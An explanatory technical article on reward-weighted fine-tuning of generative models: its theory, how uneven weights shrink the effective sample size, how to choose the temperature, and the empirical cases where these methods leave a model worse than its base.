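# Why some reward-weighted fine-tuning methods degrade models instead of aligning them

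## What is reward-weighted fine-tuning, and what counts as degrading a model?

Reward-weighted fine-tuning is a family of methods for adjusting a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, after its main training. A developer collects sample outputs, usually from the model itself, and gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. The developer then trains the model to imitate the samples, giving high-scoring ones more weight or discarding low-scoring ones. The methods come from robotics. Developers now use them to make language models better at mathematics, programming and acting as software agents, and to make image models produce pictures that match a prompt or that people like. Developers like these methods partly because they reuse ordinary training code and training stays stable.

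Reward-weighted fine-tuning sometimes makes a model worse. The model may get a lower reward, generate poorer images, or give the same few answers repeatedly. In this report, "worse" means worse than the base model, which is the model just before the fine-tuning in question, even if earlier training had already taught it to follow instructions.

### Models, likelihood and reward

For each prompt x, a generative model defines a probability distribution over outputs, where p(y|x) is the probability of output y. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so p(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the answers in example prompt-answer pairs more probable. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average of −log p(y|x) over those pairs. Because probabilities sum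 to one, making some answers more likely makes others less likely, which is the only way this training discourages bad answers.

For images, p(y|x) is too hard to compute exactly. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. During training, the developer adds noise to a known image, the network predicts how to remove it, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that this loss comes from a bound on the log-likelihood, not the log-likelihood itself. Flow matching is similar. The network learns a velocity at each point and time that carries noise towards an image, and the loss is again a squared error. Reward weighting multiplies each image's squared error by a weight, using the error in place of −log p(y|x).

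The reward r(x,y) can come from a learned reward model, a rule or a correctness check. Black and colleagues used an aesthetic score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, and also an image's file size after compression. For a program, the reward may be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The developer wants the trained model's outputs to have a high average reward. Reward weighting works toward this indirectly, by training the model to imitate selected examples.

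### One loss, three common weights

The general loss is

L = −average of w(x,y) · log p(y|x),

where the weight w is never negative and rises with the reward. If every weight equals 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes. Three weights are common:

- Linear: w = r, for rewards that are never negative.
- Exponential: w = exp(βr), where a larger β makes training more selective. This is reward-weighted regression, or RWR.
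- Binary: w = 1 if the reward reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. This is filtered behaviour cloning.

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, minimising the loss yields the tilted distribution, which is the distribution that supplied the samples, multiplied by the weights and rescaled to sum to one. Fan, Shen and colleagues prove this for flow-matching image models in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025). For example, suppose a base model gives answers A, B and C with the probabilities in the top row below, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 3.

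| Distribution | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.70 |
| Linear weights | 29% | 35% | 35% | 2.06 |
| Exponential weights, β = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 2.35 |
| Binary weights, reward at least 2 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2.40 |

Binary weights ignore every difference above the threshold, so B stays more likely than C although C is better. Linear weights depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 to each reward changes the weights to 11, 12 and 13, and training then barely changes the model. Exponential weights avoid this problem because the added constant cancels in the rescaling, but they are very sensitive to β. Doubling β puts 80% of the probability on C.

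Exponential weights also follow from a trade-off between reward and staying close to the base model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the exponentially tilted distribution exactly maximises average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so a larger β allows more drift in exchange for reward.

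Real training only approximates this because samples are finite. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative.

### The binary case and its many names

Much of the literature on reward weighting uses other names for it. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, describe filtered behaviour cloning as fitting only the top fraction of a dataset, ranked by total reward. A filter that keeps the top tenth discards 90% of the training data. This can help when many of the examples are poor, but it only loses useful data when all of them are expert work.

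When the model wrote the examples itself, the method is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) fits this and several related methods into one scheme that alternates between generating samples and training on them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning goes through the scheme once, while expert iteration repeats it. In the original form of expert iteration, a search procedure around the model supplied the better examples, but later work mostly just samples many times. The paper's own version, ReST-EM, has a reward-weighted loss, but its rewards are always 0 or 1, so weighting examples linearly by reward has the same effect as keeping only those with reward 1.

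Best-of-n fine-tuning keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates for each prompt. This is also a binary weight, but its threshold varies by prompt, so the best candidate is kept even when all n are bad. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes one remedy. Its method samples several chains of reasoning from a teacher model and picks the one that most helps to predict the right recommendation, but discards it if it gives no improvement over predicting without it.

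These techniques are common. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, call cloning of curated data the predominant form of supervised fine-tuning for large language models. They show that it maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective when rewards are sparse, which may explain why it often works. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, describe rejection sampling as standard practice for language-model agents. In their tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, leaving failed runs out of the training data raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4%.

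### From robot arms to language and image models

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, introduced reward-weighted regression (RWR) to teach robot arms. They judged gradient methods too slow for learning on a live robot, and random search too likely to produce commands that a physical machine should not execute. They built on a 1997 framework by Dayan and Hinton that treats rewards as if they were probabilities and therefore needs them to be positive, so they passed the reward through an exponential. Each update then reduced to weighted least squares, a well-behaved calculation. A simulated arm with three degrees of freedom learned to follow a path in about two hours, with motor commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. An arm with seven degrees of freedom took about six hours, and its commands were further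 from the optimum.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) subtracts a baseline, the reward expected in the given situation, from the reward inside the exponent. Applied to prompts, this divides all the weights for one prompt by the same number. The ranking of answers to that prompt stays the same, but a prompt on which every answer scores well no longer dominates training. The method also reuses data from earlier versions of the model and caps the largest weights, because extreme ones could make the gradients explode.

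The weight in advantage-weighted regression is positive even for a bad example, so the model still imitates it a little. A signed weight is instead the reward minus the baseline, with no exponential, so an output that scores below the baseline gets a negative weight and training lowers its probability. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method now often used as the comparison for language models, uses signed weights. It samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

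Image researchers began using reward weighting in 2023. Black and colleagues tried exponential and binary weights over repeated rounds, and they describe an earlier image study by Lee and colleagues as the one-round version of this approach. Current work tends to add a restraint. For example, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) weights the velocity loss by reward and adds an anchor term that penalises the model for moving away from a reference model.

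### Fixed data and fresh samples

A developer can run the procedure once on a fixed dataset, or alternate between drawing samples from the latest model and training on them. Data is on-policy if it was sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if it came from any other source, including older versions of the same model. In practice this is a matter of degree, because samples from the base model are on-policy at the first training step and become slightly less so with each step after it.

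More rounds can help. With Google's PaLM 2-L, Singh and colleagues reached 41.9% on the MATH benchmark after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. On the smaller APPS programming set, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered scores, probably because the model overfitted to a small set of problems. The team restarted from the base model in every round instead of continuing from the last one, which did no worse on APPS and transferred much better to a separate programming test. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off for flow models, in which fresh samples improve exploration but also make some penalty on drift essential. Without a penalty, the model may undergo mode collapse, putting nearly all its probability on a few kinds of output.

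### What to measure

Whether a model has got worse depends on what one measures, and there are four broad candidates.

The most direct measure of degradation is the trained reward itself, averaged over new outputs and preferably on new prompts. The next is held-out quality, meaning any judgement not used in training. For images, this is often human ratings or the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures the distance between generated and reference images, so lower is better. A model's aesthetic score can rise while people like its images less.

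Variety has to be measured separately. One common measure is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and low when it is nearly certain of one. Another is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves each of two problems half the time and a model that always solves one and never the other both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 8, the first model reaches 99.6% while the second stays at 50%, so pass@k at large k detects problems that a model can no longer solve.

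Pass@k does not detect other losses, such as a drop in the variety of correct answers. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) stress in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that the formula depends only on p, the probability that a single sample is correct. A model that has one way of writing a correct proof therefore gets the same score as a model that has ten, if they succeed equally often.

The last possible sign of degradation is a decline in unrelated abilities. Singh and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, and found no major decline from the base model on any of them.

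These measures don't always change together, and the pattern can differ between projects. In the experiments of Rath and colleagues, rejection-sampling fine-tuning lowered accuracy and raised entropy. By contrast, *MusaCoder* (2026), a project that trains models to write code for graphics processors, reports that rejection sampling improved the model's fit to the task but severely narrowed its range of solutions. The developers responded by keeping every correct program for a prompt rather than only the fastest.

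### Worse than what?

Papers often say that reward weighting "underperforms", which can mean three different things. The fine-tuned model may be worse than the base model on the reward it was trained for, which means the training failed to meet its own objective. It may be worse than the base model on something else, such as variety or an unrelated skill, which can be an acceptable tradeoff. Or it may only be worse than a model trained with another method, in which case it may still be much better than the base model.

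Whether fine-tuning appears to have degraded a model depends on what the result is compared with, as *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) shows. Chaudhry trained a four-billion-parameter language model on counting problems with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and with GRPO, using the same prompts and correctness check for both. On the set of prompts that the base model sometimes solved, the base model scored 67.3%, rejection sampling 66.9% and GRPO 77.8%. Rejection sampling did much worse than GRPO but barely changed the base model's accuracy. Those figures are for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. With random sampling, the base model got 42.5% right and the three rejection-sampling variants got between 51.2% and 54.4%, though better answer formatting might account for the improvement. The clearest drop in greedy accuracy was 1.4 points, after training on easy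 problems alone.

Rath and colleagues found that rejection sampling made a model worse than its base. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sampled eight answers to each of 1,500 school arithmetic problems, and trained on the shortest correct one, so the selection favoured brevity as well as accuracy. In every repetition of the experiment, accuracy on new problems of the same kind fell 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points below the base model's. Training with GRPO raised accuracy by about five points on the same test. On hard competition problems, which neither method had trained on, the rejection-sampled model scored 3 to 3.5 points below the base model when allowed only a few attempts per problem. GRPO still beat it at one and two attempts, but was statistically indistinguishable from the base model, with a point estimate slightly below it. Without the base model's score, GRPO's lead on these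 problems could be mistaken for an improvement over the base model.

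## Should reward weighting ever make a model worse in theory?

Under ideal conditions, reward weighting cannot lower the average of the reward it trains on. But the gain can be so small that ordinary training errors outweigh it. Even ideal training can make a model worse at things the reward does not measure.

### Why the average reward should rise

Take a single prompt, and let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the distribution that supplied the samples. As explained above, ideal training with weights w(y) leads to the tilted distribution

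q(y) = w(y) · p(y) / E[w],

where E means an average over samples from p. This follows because the weighted loss is E[w] times the cross-entropy between q and the model, and cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match.

The average reward under q is E[wr] / E[w]. The covariance of w and r is E[wr] − E[w]E[r], so

average reward under q = E[r] + Cov(w, r) / E[w].

The covariance cannot be negative if the weight rises with the reward. For any two answers, the one with the higher reward has at least as high a weight, so the difference in weight times the difference in reward is never negative. The average of this product over random pairs of answers is twice the covariance.

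*An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) shows that, for linear weights (w = r), the gain in average reward from a round of training is the variance of the reward divided by its average. A model whose answers all earn about the same reward therefore gains almost nothing. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to tasks with many steps, where the weight is the total reward expected after an action. It proves that no round of training lowers the expected reward from any situation, and that repeated rounds converge to the best possible behaviour. Repeated rounds also reduce variety, since *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that the variance of the reward vanishes as its average rises.

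The covariance formula also applies to any other property z of the answers, such as accuracy or length. The average of z changes by Cov(w, z) / E[w]. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, and confident answers are less accurate. Perfect training would then make the model less accurate while raising its reward.

### What the result assumes

The guarantee depends on four main conditions:

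- **Exact likelihood.** The loss has to be the true log-likelihood or have the same ideal solution. The squared error used for flow-matching image models qualifies, by the proof of Fan and colleagues, but a real network only approximates the ideal solution.
- **Enough data and capacity.** The samples have to represent p well, and the model has to be able to fit q. Štrupl and colleagues point out that when a model cannot fit everything, the loss gives more weight to errors in situations that are common and already have a high expected reward.
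- **Data from the base model.** The formula compares q with whatever supplied the samples. If a dataset has an average reward of 0.5 and tilting raises this to 0.6, a base model that already earns 0.74 will get worse by imitating it.
- **A correct reward.** If the weights come from a flawed reward, their covariance with the true reward may be negative.

Off-policy data can also help. Ghosh and colleagues note that the best source of samples is the optimal model, so data from a better model may be preferable to the base model's own.

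In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) studied the case where some of the feedback is wrong. In their model, a company shows users several outputs and trains the next version on the ones they choose. Most users choose according to the true reward r, but some follow a different reward s. If the covariance of exp(r) and exp(s) across the model's outputs is zero or positive, the average of exp(r) cannot fall. A negative covariance removes that guarantee, and adding real data to the training set does not restore it.

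Random rewards create another exception, even when the reward is correct on average. Suppose answer A always earns 0.6, while answer B earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A base model that picks them equally often averages 0.55. With weights of exp(2r), A has a weight of 3.32 and B has an average weight of 4.19, because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to B's occasional high reward. The tilted model picks B 56% of the time, and its average reward falls to 0.544. Linear weights avoid this problem because an answer's average weight is its average reward. Peters and Schaal claimed that a broad class of increasing transformations would leave the best behaviour unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues showed that this is false and restricted their own proof to linear transformations.

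The result also assumes that answers are sampled at random. It does not guarantee an improvement under greedy decoding, which may not produce the most probable answer.

### How large is the gain?

Suppose a base model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. The table shows the ideal result of linear weighting, first with these rewards and then with 10 added to each. The last column uses the original rewards in every row.

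| Distribution | Reward 1 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.740 |
| Linear weights | 67.6% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 0.935 |
| Linear weights after adding 10 | 51.2% | 30.2% | 18.6% | 0.753 |

Adding 10 to every reward does not change which answer is best or by how much. The variance of the reward is still 0.1444, but the average weight rises from 0.74 to 10.74, so the gain shrinks from 0.195 to 0.013. The added constant does not affect exponential weights, but a small β makes their target equally weak. With β = 0.1, the ideal average in this example is 0.754.

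A weak target leaves little room for error. If training misses the third row's target by shifting 1.4 percentage points of probability from the best answer to the worst, the model ends up slightly worse than its base. With the original weights, the same kind of error would have to shift almost 20 points to make the model worse than its base.

Ghosh and colleagues proved a more general version of this for linear weights. If the trained model is closer to the target than the base model was, as measured by KL divergence, its average reward is certain to be higher than the base model's, even if it doesn't reach the target. In the example, the base model's divergence from the target is 0.229 with the original rewards but only 0.0006 after adding 10 to them, so the guarantee allows about 360 times less error. A model with more error than the guarantee allows may improve or get worse. Fine-tuning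 a large network on a limited set of samples would probably leave an error above 0.0006.

### Why the constant matters on fixed data

In reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward is often harmless. A basic on-policy gradient step samples answers from the current model and averages r(y) · ∇log p(y), where ∇log p(y) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. Adding a constant c to the reward adds c times the average of ∇log p(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. In a finite batch the average is not exactly zero, so a large constant adds noise but does not change the expected direction.

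On fixed data, the cancellation holds only for the first update. After that, the model no longer matches the distribution that supplied the samples, but training keeps raising the probability of those samples. *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (Le Roux, 2016) showed that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to adding a penalty of c times the KL divergence between the sampling distribution and the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives the same result for language models. The penalty has zero slope at the starting point, so it doesn't affect the first update, but it pulls the model back more strongly as the model moves away. In the three-answer example, adding 10 to every reward creates a penalty with a coefficient of 10, while the original rewards never exceed 1.

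Le Roux was working on online advertising, where a company may collect about a billion samples before it can release an updated model. The reward there is the payment from a click minus the cost of the advert, so it can be negative. If a single outcome has a reward of −β, keeping all weights non-negative means adding β to every reward, which slows learning from all the other outcomes. Discarding the negative outcome avoids the slowdown but loses the guarantee of improvement. Subtracting a baseline can strengthen the target again, but it makes some weights negative.

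### Filtering raises a lower bound

Filtered behaviour cloning has a similar theoretical justification. Qin and Springenberg start with the average reward of the model being trained, J, and rewrite it as an average over samples from a reference distribution, which may be the base model or a human expert:

J = E[ R(y) · p(y) / p_ref(y) ].

Here p is the model being trained, p_ref is the reference distribution, and the ratio corrects for how much more or less often the model would produce each sample. They then use the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, which Le Roux and earlier researchers had also applied to this problem. Substituting the ratio for x gives

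J ≥ E[ R(y) · log p(y) ] + constant.

The right-hand side is reward-weighted log-likelihood. If R is 1 for examples that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, this log-likelihood becomes the ordinary one on the examples that pass. Filtered behaviour cloning therefore maximises a lower bound on the average reward.

The bound is exact when the model matches the reference distribution and loosens as they diverge. In the three-answer example with linear weights, it guarantees an average reward of at least 0.909 after ideal training, while the actual average is 0.935. The reward must be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which repeats the proof, also assumes that the trained model produces only outputs that the reference distribution could produce. Filtering has a related practical limit, because a correct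 answer that is never sampled contributes nothing to training.

Maximising a lower bound on the reward does not necessarily maximise the reward itself, as Qin and Springenberg illustrate with a choice between two levers. The left lever pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while the right lever always pays 1, so the best strategy is always to pull right. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of left and right pulls. The filter treats a lucky left pull the same as a right pull, so it keeps half of the left pulls and all of the right ones. Left pulls then make up one-third of the filtered data, and a model that imitates the filtered data perfectly earns 5/6 on average. This is better than the 3/4 earned in the original data, but worse than the 1 earned by always pulling right.

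The model here falls short of what a better method would produce, but it is not worse than the base model. More samples would not close the gap, because the one-third/two-thirds split already assumes unlimited data.

### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg propose a correction called importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, or iw-SFT. It keeps the filtered dataset but multiplies each example's log-likelihood by

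q(y) / p_ref(y),

where q is now a delayed copy of the model being trained. Examples that the model has come to favour since training began get more weight. The bound becomes exact as q approaches the current model.

In the lever example, the copy at first matches the reference distribution, so every weight is 1 and training leads to the usual one-third/two-thirds split. Once the copy catches up to the trained model, a left pull has a weight of 2/3 and a right pull has a weight of 4/3. A perfect fit to the newly weighted data reduces the share of left pulls to 1/5, and the next two updates reduce it to 1/9 and 1/17. The average reward rises from 0.833 to 0.900, 0.944 and 0.971. In this ideal case, the procedure gives the same results as repeatedly sampling from the latest model and filtering again, but needs no new samples.

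The main risk is extreme weights. For text, the weight of a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the copy makes each token only 1% more likely than the reference model does, a 1,000-token answer gets a weight of about 21,000. In their language-model experiments, Qin and Springenberg therefore limit both the ratio for each token, to between 0.2 and 1.8, and the weight of the whole answer. They acknowledge that these limits can change the solution training reaches, for better or worse. The method also needs memory for an additional reference model.

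In the reported tests, a language model trained with iw-SFT on curated reasoning examples scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, outperforming ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. The method could also improve on behaviour cloning in simulated control tasks.

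*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later found that iw-SFT behaved much like the paper's own method, PSFT, during training, but that PSFT ended up performing better. This result compares iw-SFT with PSFT, not with the base model. The version of iw-SFT it tested also weighted each token separately, whereas Qin and Springenberg weight whole answers.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) identifies a different weight as a key reason why ordinary fine-tuning generalises less well than reinforcement learning. When the fine-tuning gradient is rewritten as an average over the model's own samples, each matching example has a weight of 1/p(y), which is largest for the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

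Weights that depend on the model's own predictions may also reinforce themselves. *PriFT* (2026) examined this in DFT, a method that counters the 1/p(y) weight by multiplying the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DFT raised the probabilities of already likely tokens much closer to 1, lowered those of unlikely tokens more, and moved the model further from its pretrained state. *PriFT* proposes calculating the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, so that changes during training cannot affect them. The experiment did not test iw-SFT, but the delayed copy used in iw-SFT follows the model as it changes, so a similar feedback loop is possible.

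## How do uneven weights reduce the data the model learns from?

Weighting examples by a correct reward raises the average reward when samples are unlimited, but when they are limited, the result also depends on how evenly the weight is spread across the examples. If one example in a batch of 1,000 carries half of the total weight, the model learns largely from that example.

### Effective sample size

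The effective sample size (ESS) converts a set of uneven weights into an equivalent number of equally weighted examples:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Ten examples with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 10. If one has a weight of 10 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the ESS is 19² / 109, or about 3.3. With binary weights, the ESS is the number of examples that pass the filter, because k weights of 1 give k² / k = k.

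A lower ESS makes training noisier. Each update uses a weighted average of the gradients in a batch. If the weights add up to one and the gradients are independent with variance V, the variance of this average is V times the sum of the squared weights, which equals V/ESS. A batch of 1,000 examples with an ESS of 40 therefore gives updates about as noisy as those from an equally weighted batch of 40. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation for language models and notes that it needs the weights and gradients to be only weakly correlated.

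### Exponential weights and the spread of rewards

For exponential weights, w = exp(βr), the ESS depends on β multiplied by the spread of the rewards. Suppose the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(βr) is then exp(βμ + β²σ²/2). The squared weight is exp(2βr), and its average is exp(2βμ + 2β²σ²). In a large sample of n examples,

ESS/n ≈ E[w]² / E[w²] = exp(2βμ + β²σ²) / exp(2βμ + 2β²σ²) = exp(−β²σ²).

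With 1,000 examples, the formula gives an ESS of about 368 at βσ = 1 and 18 at βσ = 2. At βσ = 3 it gives 0.1, which is impossible because the ESS is always at least 1. The formula assumes a sample large enough to include the very rare high rewards that dominate the average squared weight, and 1,000 examples are too few for that. The table therefore also shows the ESS when the 1,000 rewards are spread as they would be in a typical sample.

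| βσ | Ideal gain in average reward | ESS from the formula | ESS in a typical sample | Top example's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 standard deviations | 990 | 990 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 779 | about 780 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 368 | about 390 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | about 50 | 9% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | about 11 | 26% |

At βσ = 3, ten examples typically hold nearly two-thirds of the weight. In about one sample in 30, the best reward is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and that example alone holds more than three-quarters of the weight.

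The same limit applies to other weights. *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025) notes that the effective sample size, as a share of the sample, estimates 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far the target distribution is from the distribution the samples came from. Any weights meant to change the model a lot will therefore draw on a small part of the data.

### Noise, memorisation and overrated outputs

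When the effective sample size (ESS) is low, each update depends mostly on a few examples, so its direction varies from batch to batch. More passes over the same data don't average this noise away, because the same examples dominate every pass and the model starts to memorise them. At βσ = 2, the top example has about 90 times the weight it would have if all examples were weighted equally, so three passes train on it about as heavily as 270 passes of ordinary fine-tuning.

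Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found this kind of overfitting in simulated control tasks. They point out that one example with a weight of e¹⁰ can dominate others with weights like e². The first counts as much as about 3,000 of the others. On a maze task with only 100,000 recorded steps, advantage-weighted regression overfitted severely at an inverse temperature (the equivalent of β) of 3. Another method, which followed the gradient of a learned value function, did at least as well in 15 of 16 settings. Weighting was usually the weaker method, but this comparison doesn't show that it was worse than copying the data without weights.

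A low ESS is not always harmful. Kumar, Peng and Levine wrote in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) that exponential weights "necessarily reduce the effective sample size", yet adding such weights to their method substantially improved its results on standard control benchmarks. Their training set held 100,000 recent steps and gained 2,000 new ones each round, and that may have been enough data for fairly simple tasks.

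Errors in the reward make the weights more uneven and exaggerate the improvement in quality. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, with variances q² and e². Exponential weighting raises the average score by β(q² + e²), but average true quality rises by only βq². If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is not real, and with βq = 1 the errors reduce the ESS from 37% of the sample to 14%.

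In this ideal case, true quality still rises. A small sample offers less protection because the highest-scoring outputs tend to include the most overrated ones. If two or three of those dominate training, the model may learn whatever quirk inflated their scores. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analysed a related problem, in which a system generates several answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher rewards. The error was lowest when the system favoured high rewards moderately. Favouring them more strongly could amplify the mismatch between the reward model and the true reward, and a larger mismatch required gentler selection.

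### The temperature dilemma

The choice of β, often expressed as a temperature of 1/β, is therefore a trade-off between higher reward and more effective data. At βσ = 0.1, almost every example counts, but even perfect training would raise the average reward by only a tenth of a standard deviation. At βσ = 3, the target is much better than the base model, but there may be too little effective data to reach it.

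A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. With normal rewards, the KL divergence between the target and the base model is β²σ²/2. A standard statistical approximation says that a model with d adjustable parameters, fitted to m examples, ends up at a KL divergence of about d/(2m) from its target. If the ESS takes the place of m, the ratio of the first distance to the second is

nβ²σ² · exp(−β²σ²) / d.

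This ratio peaks at βσ = 1 and falls towards zero on both sides. When the ratio is below one, the trained model is further from the target than the base model was, and training may have made it worse. Large networks don't follow this approximation closely, partly because fine-tuning usually stops well before a full fit, but the approximation shows how training can fail when βσ is very small or very large.

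*GDRO* (2026) shows a similar pattern in image models. It trains a diffusion model using a target distribution over a group of images, which it calculates from their rewards and a temperature. A temperature of 0.05 worked best. At 0.025, training became unstable and performance collapsed, while above 0.05 the model learned too little from the high-reward images.

A developer can partly avoid the dilemma by spreading a large change over several rounds. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026), which presents a method for language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, calls direct reweighting towards a strongly tilted target "usually an untenable strategy" because the high-variance weights cause mode collapse. The method instead approaches the target in small steps. With normally distributed rewards, four rounds at βσ = 0.5 lead to the same ideal target as one round at βσ = 2. By the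 formula, about 78% of the examples are effective in each small round, compared with less than 2% in the single large one. But the developer has to generate new samples for each round, and repeated rounds can narrow the range of the model's outputs.

The ESS can also be used to set the size of each step. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) raises the weights to the largest power between 0 and 1 that keeps the ESS above a threshold. *SMCEvolve* (2026) applies a similar rule to an evolutionary search for scientific discoveries. Neither method is reward-weighted fine-tuning, but the rule would be easy to apply there. With normally distributed rewards, keeping the ESS above half the sample size would limit βσ to about 0.83 per round.

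### A temperature sweep for recommenders

*Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of temperatures on models that predict which film or book a user will choose next. It weighted each recorded choice by exp(r/λ), where r is the user's rating and λ is the temperature, equal to 1/β. It then measured how highly the models ranked choices that users had rated at least 4.5 out of 5. On all three public datasets, performance peaked at a λ of roughly 0.5 to 1 and fell on either side. The pattern was the same at the best training epoch and at the last one, so early stopping does not explain it.

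The researchers attribute the decline at low λ to noise in the ratings. A low ESS is probably not the main cause, because ratings have a maximum. Even at a very low λ, all examples with the top rating have equal weight, so the ESS cannot fall below the number of such examples. High ratings are common in this kind of data. For example, the Amazon Books test set alone has 424,271 cases rated 4.5 or higher.

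The evidence for the noise explanation is limited too. The researchers prove a bound on how much noise can reduce performance. The bound loosens as λ falls, but it is too loose to predict where performance should peak. For the 3,706 films in MovieLens 1M, with noise of half a star and 95% confidence, the version that does not depend on λ limits the loss only to 4.9 stars, more than the whole range of a five-star scale. The researchers recommend choosing λ by testing.

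They also compared exponential weights with linear weights, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and a version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can move the model, and DPO raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. The table shows the change from the base model in NDCG@10, a measure that is higher when the right item appears near the top of the first ten recommendations.

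| Dataset | Linear weights | Exponential weights | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | +10.2% | +12.3% | −76.8% | −93.0% |
| MovieLens 20M | +5.4% | +9.1% | −33.6% | −88.8% |
| Amazon Books | +6.4% | +8.5% | −71.3% | −97.6% |

On a fourth dataset, from Netflix, exponential weights scored 106% higher than linear ones, but the published results for that dataset don't include the base model's score.

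Both kinds of weighting improved on the base model, while PPO and DPO made it much worse on this held-out measure. But the comparison also reflects different training signals, because weighting used people's actual ratings, while PPO and DPO used a learned reward model that predicted ratings poorly. On MovieLens 1M, the reward model's mean squared error was 1.22, compared with 0.92 for predicting each film's average rating.

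PPO raised the average score from this reward model by 15.8% on MovieLens 1M while its recommendations got worse, which suggests that it exploited the reward model's errors. Such exploitation cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO was also meant to raise this score, yet its score on the same dataset fell by 12.8%, to below the base model's. The researchers expect PPO and DPO to do better where reward models generalise well.

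### When the weights stop mattering

Weights can also lose their effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". After 1,000 epochs, the weighted networks were almost indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

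A network that can classify every training image correctly can drive the loss on all of them towards zero, without sacrificing accuracy on one to improve on another. The weights therefore mainly affect how quickly it learns each image. In experiments, removing some of the examples from one class did change the final network. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

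Later work supports this account. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the result by the kinds of solution gradient descent tends to find. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the earlier demonstrations all used losses with exponential tails, such as the standard cross-entropy loss.

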